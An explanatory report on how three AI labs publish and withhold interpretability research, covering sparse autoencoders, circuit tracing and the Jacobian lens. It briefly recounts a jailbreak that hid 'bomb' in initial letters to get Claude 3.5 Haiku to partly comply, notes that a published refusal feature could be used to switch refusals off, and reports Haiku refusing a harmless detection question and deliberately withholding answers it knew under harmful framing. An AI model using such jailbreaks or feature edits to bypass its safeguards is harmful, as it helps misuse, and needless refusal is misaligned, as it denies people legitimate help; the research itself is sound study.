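# How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish, and withhold, their interpretability research

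## What interpretability research produces, and why a lab might hold it back

Interpretability research explains the behaviour of an artificial intelligence (AI) model by studying the computation inside it, not only its outputs. The models studied are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, that an automatic training process adjusts until the program performs well. Developers design the training process, but they do not write the steps the finished network follows to reach an answer. The company that built a network therefore knows little more than anyone else about why it gave a particular answer, although the company can examine the network's internal computation.

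Much of the best-known work on language models, the networks behind chatbots, comes from three companies: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models that run it; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. All three earn money from the models their interpretability researchers study, and each decides how much of the research outsiders may see.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by 29 researchers from companies and universities, compares interpretability research to taking apart an unfamiliar engine. Researchers break a network into simpler parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. In one example, a small network learned to add numbers on a cycle, as one adds hours on a clock. It used Fourier transforms, which re-express numbers as waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would,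 and researchers understood this only in retrospect. The hope for larger models is practical as well as scientific. Someone who knows how a model reaches its answers could watch for signs of dangerous behaviour or predict what the model will do in untested situations.

### From activations to features

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token.

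Reading the list one number at a time does not work well, because a single number tends to respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues give the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network can represent more concepts than its list has numbers, as long as only a few are present at any moment. Each concept then corresponds to a pattern across the whole list. A pattern that tracks one recognisable concept is called a feature; *Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives "past tense", "character names" and "sentiment" as examples. OpenAI's papers often use "latent" instead, which Sharkey and colleagues attribute to the many meanings of "feature".

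A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that searches for such patterns without a list of concepts to look for. It rewrites each set of activations as a few active features out of a very large set, and it is trained to lose as little as possible in doing so. In an invented example, far smaller than any real one, suppose that a model computes only three activations per token, and that for the last word of a sentence they are (3.4, 3.7, 2.0). The SAE has five features, each with a direction, which is also a list of three numbers. To score a feature, the SAE multiplies each activation by the matching number in the direction and adds up the results. The first feature's direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), so its score is 0.6 × 3.4 + 0.8 × 3.7 + 0 × 2.0 = 5.0.

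| Feature | Direction | Score | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5.0 | yes |
| Past tense | (0, 0, 1) | 2.0 | yes |
| Question | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.5 | no |
| Legal language | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −0.44 | no |
| Sport | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −0.62 | no |

This SAE keeps the two highest scores and sets the others to zero. It then rebuilds the activations as 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 2). The original was (3.4, 3.7, 2.0), so the error is (0.4, −0.3, 0). The squares of the error add up to 0.25, just under 1% of the 29.25 for the original activations. Training repeats this over many tokens and adjusts the directions to reduce the squared error.

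In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI adopted the rule of keeping a fixed number of scores. In symbols, z = TopK(W(h − b)) and ĥ = Dz + b, where h is the activations, z the scores, ĥ the reconstruction and b an offset, which is zero in the example. W holds the directions for scoring and D the directions for rebuilding. The example uses one set for both, but a real SAE has two. Earlier SAEs instead used a penalty on the total of the scores, which had the side effect of shrinking every score towards zero.

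If the SAE in the example had also kept the "Question" feature, there would have been no error, since 0.5 × (0.8, −0.6, 0) is exactly (0.4, −0.3, 0). Using fewer active features makes the SAE's account of an activation easier to read but less complete. Sharkey and colleagues report an experiment that measured the effect of this loss in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Replacing the true activations with SAE reconstructions cut performance by 10% when the SAE had been trained on text for one task, and by 40% when it had been trained on general text.

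An SAE only numbers its features, and the researcher added the names in the table. To name a feature, a person or another model reads the texts on which it is active and proposes a label. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the much broader label "stop" still got a high score. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats every label as a hypothesis. One way to test a label is to edit the activations and let the model continue. To switch off "Past tense" in the example, a researcher subtracts 2 × (0, 0, 1), which leaves (3.4, 3.7, 0), and checks whether the model's next words change tense. Subtracting from the original activations is better than using the edited reconstruction, (3, 4, 0), because the reconstruction also contains the SAE's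 error, which makes the result harder to interpret.

A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it imitates what one part of the model computes. It takes in the activations before that part and uses a few active features to reproduce the activations after it. Researchers can then trace which features lead to which others and link them into circuits, which are groups of features that together produce a behaviour.

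### Layers of disclosure

How much an outsider can do with any of this depends first on the kind of model. A production model is one that a lab sells or serves to the public while keeping the weights private. Customers send and receive text, and the activations stay on the company's computers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it, and record its activations at any layer, for any text.

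For either kind of model, a lab can release its interpretability work in layers. The table runs from the least open to the most.

| What the lab releases | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| A finding in words | Take it into account, without being able to check it |
| The method | Write software to repeat the work on another model |
| The code | Repeat the work on another model quickly, and look for mistakes in the software |
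| A feature viewer, a website that shows features beside texts on which they are active | Judge the labels, and find features that the paper passes over |
| The trained SAE | Look for the same features in new texts, given the activations |
| The activations, recorded for a stock of texts | Run the trained SAE on those texts, or train a rival SAE |
| The model's weights | Record any activations, edit them, and see how the output changes |

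Lamsiyah and colleagues propose grades of evidence that suggest how much each layer can support. A label based only on selected examples counts as weak support, which is all a reader can get from a viewer that shows only a feature's strongest examples. For moderate support, the label must predict which unseen texts will activate the feature and which will not, and testing this requires the trained SAE and fresh activations. Claims about what a feature does inside the model require edits of the kind described above, which involve running the model. If the weights are private, only the lab and people it permits can make those edits.

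A lab can release more of its interpretability work for one model than for another. Gao and colleagues released both code and trained sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small, whose weights are public, but only a viewer for their GPT-4 autoencoder.

A trained SAE is of little use without the model's activations. In the small example, an outsider who obtains the five directions learns that the "French text" feature is active when the first two activations are large. To apply this to a new sentence, the outsider needs that sentence's activations, which only the model can compute. Another model's activations cannot be substituted, even if the list is equally long, because the meaning of each position comes from a model's own training. Activations from a different layer of the same model do not work either; *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) defines an SAE's input as the activations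 of one fixed layer. Without the activations, an outsider could still count the features and compare their directions to see which lie close together. Each direction also has as many numbers as the model computes activations per token, so the outsider could learn that figure, which may be a trade secret for a production model.

Labs choose which layer of their research to share and with whom. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ranks the channels by effort and reach: a private document for a few trusted readers, a post on a specialist forum, a preprint, a conference paper. The post also gives the usual arguments for openness: other researchers can build on published work and correct it, newcomers can enter the field, and authors take more care when they expect strangers to read their work. But a lab can still publish withheld work later,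 and it can hardly ever take work back once it is published.

### Four reasons for withholding

A lab might hold back research as hazardous if publishing it could help people misuse models or speed up dangerous capabilities. For example, if researchers published a description of the feature that is active when an open-weight model refuses to help with a weapon, anyone with the weights could use it to switch the refusal off. A broader worry is that a better general understanding of models helps people build more powerful ones.

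Commercial confidentiality covers information withheld to protect a lead over competitors, a trade secret or a product. One example is the number of activations per token, which is related to a model's size and therefore its cost. Gao and colleagues describe the GPT-4 layer they studied as five-sixths of the way through the network. Whatever the motive, this leaves the number of layers undisclosed.

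A lab might also hold back a finding to protect its reputation or avoid legal exposure. Here the harm would fall on the lab itself, through critics, customers or courts. In a hypothetical case, a lab discovers a feature in its model that is active on long passages memorised from copyrighted books. A paper on that feature would be good science, but publishers could also use it as evidence in a lawsuit. A lab that withheld a finding for this reason would have little cause to announce it, so this is the hardest of the four reasons to document.

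Much interpretability research may well go unpublished because writing it up is too much work. A finished paper takes months of extra experiments, figures and checking, and the staff who would write it have other work. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of informal notes from its interpretability team, includes minor points that the team is "unlikely to ever write a paper about". The team asks readers to treat the notes as they would a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Informal notes let a lab share such findings with less work, but with thinner evidence than a paper would offer.

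Several of these reasons often apply to the same item, such as a feature viewer for a production model. It displays the texts on which each feature is most active, and for a feature that tracks nerve agents, those texts might be a useful set of sources for a poisoner. The viewer could show competitors what the lab trains on, and could reproduce copyrighted or private writing. Checking millions of features for these problems would also cost money. A lab that decided against releasing the viewer could truthfully give any one of these reasons and leave out the rest.

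Weights raise the same difficulty, and the argument about them has been public. In July 2026 some US officials were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models, and critics accused Anthropic of wanting such a ban to protect its business. Anthropic's chief executive replied in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had never advocated a ban, and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* quotes his clearest example of the danger, which is that a capable model might quickly turn viruses into weapons, while defence against them would take years. The dispute was about other companies' models, but concerns about misuse and business also apply to a lab's own. A company that published the weights of its best model would lose both control over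 misuse and a large part of its income, so its refusal to publish them is little evidence of which loss matters more to it.

Comparing what a lab releases for different models can reveal more about its reasons than a single refusal. If a lab publishes a method, with code and trained SAEs, for a small open-weight model but withholds the equivalent SAEs for its product, it evidently does not consider the method too dangerous to share. The reason must then lie in the product itself, either in its secrets or in knowledge that only the larger model has.

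### The three labs and their open models

Anthropic presents its interpretability team as a foundation for safety. The team's early work mapped the internal mechanisms of models, and the team now increasingly applies its methods to models that people use. One recent project trained Claude to translate its own activations into readable text. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private, so outside researchers cannot repeat such work on Claude. Researchers in Anthropic's own fellowship programme have also worked on other companies' models. The notes of June 2026 describe a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that three of them trained on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

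OpenAI's interpretability researchers have worked both on SAEs and on models that are easier to read from the start. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports on small models trained to work in simpler, more traceable steps. A member of the team concedes in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that such models are extremely expensive to train and run, and that OpenAI will probably never train its leading models this way directly. OpenAI keeps the weights of the GPT models behind ChatGPT private, but in August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open models since GPT-2 (Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI Launches GPT-OSS, Its First ‘Open’ AI Models Since 2019*). The smaller one runs on a laptop, and by OpenAI's account the larger performs about as well as o4-mini, a model that OpenAI was selling earlier that year.

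Google DeepMind is the only one of the three labs with a long-running family of open-weight models alongside its commercial product. It keeps Gemini's weights private but releases those of Gemma, which its *Gemma* page describes as "built from the same technology that powers our Gemini models". It was still adding to the family in June 2026, when *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) announced a version for laptops. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers, among them Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, can therefore publish all of their work on Gemma, including activations that any reader can reproduce, as they did with the Gemma Scope SAEs in 2024.

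## Anthropic's Transformer Circuits thread as a publication outlet

Anthropic's interpretability team publishes much of its research on its own website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. The transformer is the type of neural network behind Claude and other chatbots, and "Circuits" was an earlier series of articles on models that process images. The series ran from March 2020 to April 2021 in *Distill*, an online journal for interactive articles about machine learning. The team explains on the Thread's home page that it would previously have submitted its new work to *Distill*. The journal had gone on hiatus, so the team followed the example of David Ha, a researcher who built websites for his projects.

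The first posts date from December 2021. The main one, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), analyzed transformers with at most two layers, while GPT-3 had 96. Alongside it, the team posted exercises, videos of informal talks and notes on two software tools, which a journal would have had little room for.

The team argues for publishing on the web because interpretability benefits from interactive articles. A claim about a feature depends on the texts that activate it, and an interactive figure lets readers look through many of them, while a printed page has space for only a few. A website also has no page limit. Bergmann (2026), in *What Anthropic’s J-space research means for the future of AI*, describes one July 2026 paper as "book-length".

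### Editors and outside readers

Posts on the thread do not go through journal peer review, in which independent experts can demand changes or recommend rejection. Many of the shorter notes credit an editor, but the editors are colleagues who also write for the thread. In Anthropic's April 2025 notes, Joshua Batson edited one piece and co-wrote another. Harish Kamath edited a May 2026 note that Nicholas Turner co-wrote, and a month later Turner edited one of Kamath's. The only note from October 2026 has no credited editor.

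Outside researchers have sometimes commented on papers before release. Elhage and colleagues added a comments section to their 2021 paper. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) includes invited comments from researchers elsewhere, among them staff at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who had already reproduced many of the paper's experiments. Such a replication is a stronger check than most referees carry out, since referees rarely rerun experiments. But the authors choose whom to invite, and the commentators cannot block publication.

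More often, the work is checked after publication. On 25 October 2024 the team posted a preliminary note on crosscoders, which are related to SAEs and find features shared between layers or between models. An open-source replication was on LessWrong two days later, according to *transformer circuits*, a list of forum posts on GreaterWrong.

### The Circuits Updates

In May 2023 the team began a second kind of post, the Circuits Updates, which it compares to remarks at a lab meeting. These posts cover minor points and early work on which the team expects to publish more. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automatic relay of the website's feed, lists each post up to July 2026. The count in the table's last row also includes an update from October 2026 and an essay from December.

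| Year | Posts on the thread | Of these, Circuits Updates |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5 | 0 |
| 2022 | 4 | 0 |
| 2023 | 7 | 2 |
| 2024 | 13 | 8 |
| 2025 | 19 | 7 |
| 2026 | at least 8 | at least 3 |

In August 2025 Anthropic described the updates as monthly, and the team published one each month from August to November. The next did not appear until 1 June 2026. The updates have also become shorter. The July 2024 update covered five topics, while those for May, June and October 2026 contain one note each.

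The main note of April 2025 grew out of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which the team had published a month earlier. In that paper, the researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku responded to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words, and the model partly complied with a request for instructions. In the April note, Anthropic's Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey described a prompt that the paper had left out. It spelled the word openly, as "B O M B", and the model refused.

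Chen and Lindsey chose this prompt as a halfway case between the disguised request and a direct one. They drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features led to which on the way to a particular output word. In the paper, the team had concluded that Haiku refuses once it recognises that a request is about *making* a bomb, and that the topic of bombs alone is not enough. But the graph for the new prompt contained no feature that seemed specific to making bombs. Features for the word "bomb" led directly to features for harmful requests. If the graph was right, the word "make" contributed almost nothing, and the model should refuse without it.

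The team replaced "make" with "detect", which made the request harmless, but the model still refused. Its reply began with the same sentence as before, which wrongly implied that the user wanted to build a bomb. The model also refused a plain question about how to detect a "B O M B", though it answered when the word was spelled normally. The spaced-out letters were therefore making the model more likely to refuse, which nobody on the team had expected.

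The method did not show why. When the researchers traced the graph back from the harmful-request features, they mostly found error nodes, which represent the part of the model's computation that the features don't capture. They guessed that the spelling resembles jailbreaks that Haiku had learned to refuse in training, but found no feature that supported this. An unexplained behaviour found with the method's help would be a weak basis for a paper, but it is useful to others who use the method.

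An appendix to the note, which matters more for outsiders, explains why readers who opened the features in the published graph would have found some that did seem to be about making bombs, contrary to the text's argument. Chen and Lindsey wrote that the public figures took their examples from an open-source dataset that was too narrow, while the researchers had named the features from internal figures based on different data. One apparent bomb-making feature was also active on a username containing "bomb", at 114.9% of its strongest activation in the public figure. Interactive figures are one of the main arguments for publishing on the web, but in this case they gave readers worse evidence than the researchers were using.

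The same update contains a note by Chen and Batson on features that are active on a large share of all tokens, which the team had often dismissed as noise. They examined the ten most active of 30 million features and offered plausible interpretations of six. In an addition dated three days after publication, they thanked Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind for pointing out two recent papers on the same subject. Those papers had found that such features tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. Chen and Batson checked their own features and found no such pairs. A referee might have asked for the same comparison before publication.

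The November 2025 note is closer to a finished study. Anthropic's Purvi Goel and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they put a statement before each question suggesting that the user would use the answer to do harm, the model's accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing.

The researchers first tested whether the harmful context changed what the model took to be true. In 93% of cases, a feature that tracks the correct answer was still more active on the correct answer than on the wrong one, so the model was withholding an answer it could identify. They next looked at the attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. The heads that normally pick out the right answer often picked out the wrong one, which ruled out the possibility that a late step swaps the answers. They traced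 the cause to a feature that is active when the model refuses a request and suggests something else. Its interaction with features that detect harm drew the heads away from the correct answer. Suppressing this one refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%.

If detecting harm in the correct answer steers the model away from it, suppressing the harm-detection feature there should undo the effect, but it did not do so consistently. Strengthening the same feature on the wrong answer did work, raising accuracy to 81%. Goel and colleagues offered several possible explanations for the inconsistency but left it to later work, along with the question of where the behaviour came from. The base model, the version before training as an assistant, had answered all 129 questions correctly with or without the harmful statement. Referees of a paper would probably have pressed for answers on both points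 and for tests on less artificial questions, but a note could be published with these gaps acknowledged.

### The thread in 2026

The larger papers of 2026 came in April, May and July. The May paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), reported on the project to translate Claude's activations into text. The July paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), described a small set of internal patterns that Claude can report on and reason with. Both papers list Anthropic as the only affiliation. Anthropic published a plainer account for the general public, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), on the same day as the July paper.

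The Circuits Updates are now often short announcements of work that appears in full elsewhere. The June note summarises a longer paper on the SAE that Anthropic's fellows trained on a Qwen model, and includes an unfavourable result. This SAE works on activations averaged over a whole message, so researchers have far fewer features to read. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, the averaged features scored 74% on a test of picking out the right message from ten, against 95% for ordinary features. But the judge preferred the averaged features 77% of the time as a complete description of a message.

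The October note shows how quickly work on the thread can lead to further work there. Gurnee and colleagues had introduced the J-lens, a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. A modified version, the R-lens, then appeared on LessWrong and was meant to be more faithful at the early layers. In October Anthropic's Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey combined that modification with one of their own. The J-lens averages measurements from many positions in a text, some of which are mostly noise. The new version groups the positions and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. The full account is on LessWrong, and the researchers released code, trained lenses and a demonstration that runs on an open-weight Qwen model.

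Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. In December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason he gives is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. The team has also spent time investigating incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems. The reports are on Anthropic's main website, so readers who follow only the thread no longer see all of the team's public work.

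### Publishing without referees

A journal could hardly match the pace of the crosscoder replication, or the three months between the J-lens and its successor. Anthropic has also helped outsiders repeat its work. The operators of Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, praise the company in *The Residual Stream* for releasing its circuit-tracing tools and for spending "significant time" helping other groups use them properly. Neuronpedia collaborates with Anthropic, so its praise is not impartial, but anyone can download the tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also released training code and trained autoencoders for open models.

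The team also publishes doubts about its own methods. In August 2025 it posted *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, about ways in which transcoders go wrong. A LessWrong post of February 2026 raised a similar problem, arguing that training encourages cross-layer transcoders, the kind used for the paper on Haiku, to learn circuits that misrepresent the model. The post came more than ten months after that paper. Referees might have raised the objection earlier, but they might also have missed it.

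The same uncertainty applies to a larger dispute over the superposition hypothesis, which much of the thread's early work relies on. Late in 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that researchers had misread the main evidence for the hypothesis. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes his estimate that about 90% of the neurons in one Qwen model have one main job, counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. If that holds up, there is less reason to look for features with SAEs. The blogger considers the work solid but "in some ways overstated", and reports that interpretability researchers were less excited than other readers. Cammarata writes that the old evidence had convinced much of the field, himself included. Referees would have come from that field, so they would probably have accepted the evidence too.

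Critics have also accused Anthropic of overselling its interpretability research. The eighth request in *Asks for Anthropic*, a list by a commentator who considers the company the best of the leading labs on safety, is that it stop exaggerating this research or leaving observers too optimistic about it. The commentator gives no example and refers readers to the researcher Stephen Casper. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee and a co-author of the thread's first paper, replied that many of the requests were impossible or failed to show a better trade-off than the present one. He answered several of them individually, but not the one about interpretability. He also described how hard it is to write accurately in public while keeping confidences, and said that he routinely shows his comments to several colleagues before posting them.

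A more specific complaint is that some early results looked cleaner than they were. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes the excitement in 2023 over a feature for "God" in a very small model. According to the post, researchers had learned by 2024 and 2025 that such a feature might be active on any vaguely religious text, or on text unrelated to religion. The post is a commentator's summary and contains no original measurements, but Chen and Lindsey's appendix documents the same kind of mistake in the thread's own figures.

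The reception of the July 2026 paper shows how framing can suggest more than a careful text claims. Gurnee and colleagues compared the patterns they described to the part of human thought that a person can report, but wrote that they "take no position" on whether this involves subjective experience. In its post for the public, Anthropic explained that an active pattern means a word is "on [Claude's] mind". Bergmann found that supporters and critics alike often took Anthropic to be claiming that its models are conscious. In the Indian Express' *AI ‘thinking’ words it never says* (2026), Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who studies consciousness, doubted that the findings came anywhere close to showing that the models are conscious.

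## What Anthropic's papers on Claude disclose and leave out

Anthropic's largest interpretability papers study Claude models that the company was selling to the public. Since 2024, the researchers have generally explained their methods fully enough for others to repeat them on an open-weight model, and published selected results on Claude with viewers for browsing them. They have generally kept the trained components and the model's dimensions private, but have been less consistent about explaining why.

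### Features in Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2023, Anthropic showed that an SAE could find readable features in a one-layer model, but nobody knew whether the method would work on a large one. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) tested it on the version of Claude 3 Sonnet that customers were using.

Anthropic's researchers recorded the model's activations at its middle layer, which they expected to hold abstract concepts, and trained SAEs to rebuild them. Training minimised ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖, where x is the activations, x̂ the reconstruction, fᵢ the score of feature i and dᵢ its direction, and λ was set to 5. The first term is the squared error. The second is the older kind of penalty on the total of the scores, with each score multiplied by the length of its direction. Without that factor, the SAE could shrink every score, lengthen every direction to match, and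 rebuild the same activations at almost no penalty.

The team trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of three sizes. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. Many features in the larger SAEs were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features in the SAE | Dead | Features left (approximate) |
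|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest SAE had 32 times as many features as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many that did anything.

The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. To test this label, the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well the text matched it for about 1,000 of the feature's activations. The strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included similar bridges and other monuments. The feature was also active on pictures of the bridge, although the team had trained the SAE only on text. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public chat with a version of its production model edited in this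 way, but users could not choose the edit.

The paper includes the equations, the figures above and a viewer in which clicking a feature opens a larger random sample of its texts. Anthropic did not release the trained SAEs, and OpenAI did not release its autoencoder for GPT-4 either. Templeton and colleagues explained some other omissions: "Claude 3 Sonnet is a proprietary model for both safety and competitive reasons". They wrote that they had therefore not reported the model's size, had left the units off certain plots and had used a simplified tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

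That explanation gives two reasons, competition and safety, without separating the omissions due to each. Competition could easily account for all three, but safety is relevant only through the broad worry about helping others build more powerful models. The team reported even the features that sound most hazardous, those for producing biological weapons, security holes in code and deception, and warned that a feature for lying does not show that the model lies.

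In May 2026 Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2026) reissued the paper as a preprint, under a licence that lets anyone copy and adapt it with credit. The licence does not cover the SAEs the paper describes.

### Tracing circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

An SAE at one layer shows which features are active, but not how one leads to another. In March 2025 the team published two papers on that problem. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) set out a method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

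Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The method replaces the MLPs with something easier to interpret.

1. The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features takes in the activations at one layer and helps to reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
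2. They put the transcoder in place of the MLPs. In a small research model, this replacement chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time, on a test that left out the easiest tokens.
3. For the prompt they want to study, they add back whatever the transcoder missed, as error nodes, and reuse the original model's attention patterns. The replacement then produces exactly the original output for that prompt.
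4. They draw an attribution graph. The strength of a link is the activation of the first feature multiplied by a weight that connects it to the second. If a "Texas" feature had an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it would contribute 2.
5. They prune the graph, which removes about nine in ten nodes and costs about 20% of the explanation, and group similar features by hand.
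6. They edit the features in the real model and check whether its behaviour changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is necessary because the replacement might reach the right answer by a different route from the original.

The main example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model could reach this answer by working out that Dallas is in Texas or by using a memorised link between the two cities, and the graph contained both routes. One ran from Dallas features through Texas features to Austin, and the other went directly from Dallas to Austin. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", so the Texas step did affect the answer.

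Lindsey and colleagues reported that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also said they had chosen their examples from these successes, so the published graphs don't show how the method performed on the other three-quarters.

The two papers disclose far more about the small research model than about Haiku, which makes it easier to see what Anthropic was protecting.

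| | Research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 18 | not given |
| Features in the largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Tokens used to train it | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Features active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Data used to train it | pretraining data | a mix of pretraining and finetuning data |
| Labels on the sample features | layers 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17 | "first layer", "mid-layer", "final layer" |

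Ameisen and colleagues published Haiku's higher error rate, which makes the method look worse, but did not disclose which layer a feature came from. They also built an interactive map of how 2,931 features for adding numbers connect, but only for the research model.

Two changes to the graphs also remove clues to the number of layers. In *Circuit Tracing*, a feature's height in a graph depends on its layer, but in the paper on Haiku it depends on the longest chain of links between the feature and the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues also merged the error nodes from all the layers into one for each token. An appendix describes both changes and notes that links still point upwards, but gives no reason for the changes. Merging the error nodes also prevents readers from seeing at which depth the method fails to capture the computation.

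Ameisen and colleagues also gave no estimate of the computation needed to train a cross-layer transcoder for Haiku, though they published estimates for two of Google's Gemma models to help others plan. An estimate for Haiku would have given readers information about the model's dimensions, because the amount of computation depends on them. A transcoder of this kind has roughly F × d × (1 + L/2) weights, where F is the number of features, d the number of activations per token and L the number of layers. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 activations per token and 26 layers. With 2 million features and 1 billion training tokens, the total is 6 × 2 million × 2,304 × 14 × 1 billion, or about 3.9 × 10²⁰ operations, close to the published estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁰.

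For Haiku, the paper gives the number of features and tokens. If it had also given the compute used, a competitor could have worked out d × (1 + L/2) and narrowed down the size of the model. The researchers may have thought that figures for open models were more useful, but the omission also protected a commercial secret.

In some respects, the 2025 papers are more open than the one on Sonnet. The team used a simplified tokenizer in 2024, but Lindsey and colleagues described special tokens in Haiku's real one, such as a "caps lock" token that marks words in capitals. Anthropic also showed an early draft to researchers at rival companies, including Leo Gao of OpenAI and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, which suggests that it did not regard the method itself as a trade secret.

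The texts shown in the viewers also changed. Those for Sonnet's features came from the SAE's training data, while those for Haiku's came from public collections of text and chat logs. Using such collections was the practice behind the misleading bomb-making features that Chen and Lindsey described a month later. One of the collections was the Pile, a well-known set of training texts, "with books removed". The researchers did not explain the removal where they listed the collections. The Pile's books included pirated copies, and authors were suing Anthropic at the time for training on them, so a legal motive seems likely.

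### The Jacobian lens

The July 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues uses the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which translates a model's activations into words the model is inclined to output, either next or later. The method does not need a trained dictionary of features.

Suppose that researchers slightly change the activations for one token at a middle layer. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activations, both for that token and for later ones. A Jacobian is a table that records how much each final number moves for a small change in each earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues computed these tables at many positions in 1,000 prompts and took the average for each layer:

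J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], for all positions t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t stands for the activations at layer ℓ and position t. The averaging matters because a single table mixes the general meaning of an activation with its role in one particular text. The model already has a table of its own, W_U, that turns final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Combining the two produces the lens:

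lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

The norm step rescales the numbers and softmax turns them into probabilities, producing a ranked list of words. An older technique, the logit lens, applies W_U without J_ℓ. It works in the last few layers but gives poor readings in earlier ones, where the model represents concepts differently.

Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer, and researchers can use these directions to edit a thought as well as read it. In an invented example with three activations, suppose the direction for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the direction for "ant" is (0, 1, 0), and the activations are (5, 1, 2). Swapping the two concepts gives (1, 5, 2). The third number stays the same because it belongs to neither concept.

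The researchers tried such a swap on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" at the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated the test on 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The swap produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

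The team also swapped the answers directly, because the "spider" direction might already contain some of the answer "8", in which case swapping it would not be evidence of reasoning. Swaps of the middle step took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17%, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer.

The researchers also tested whether the lens finds the part of the activations that matters. They built a separate representation of each middle step without using the lens, and split it into a part that word directions could describe and a remainder. The first part held only about 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. The method only covers concepts whose name is a single token, and its readings in roughly the first third of the network are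 mostly noise.

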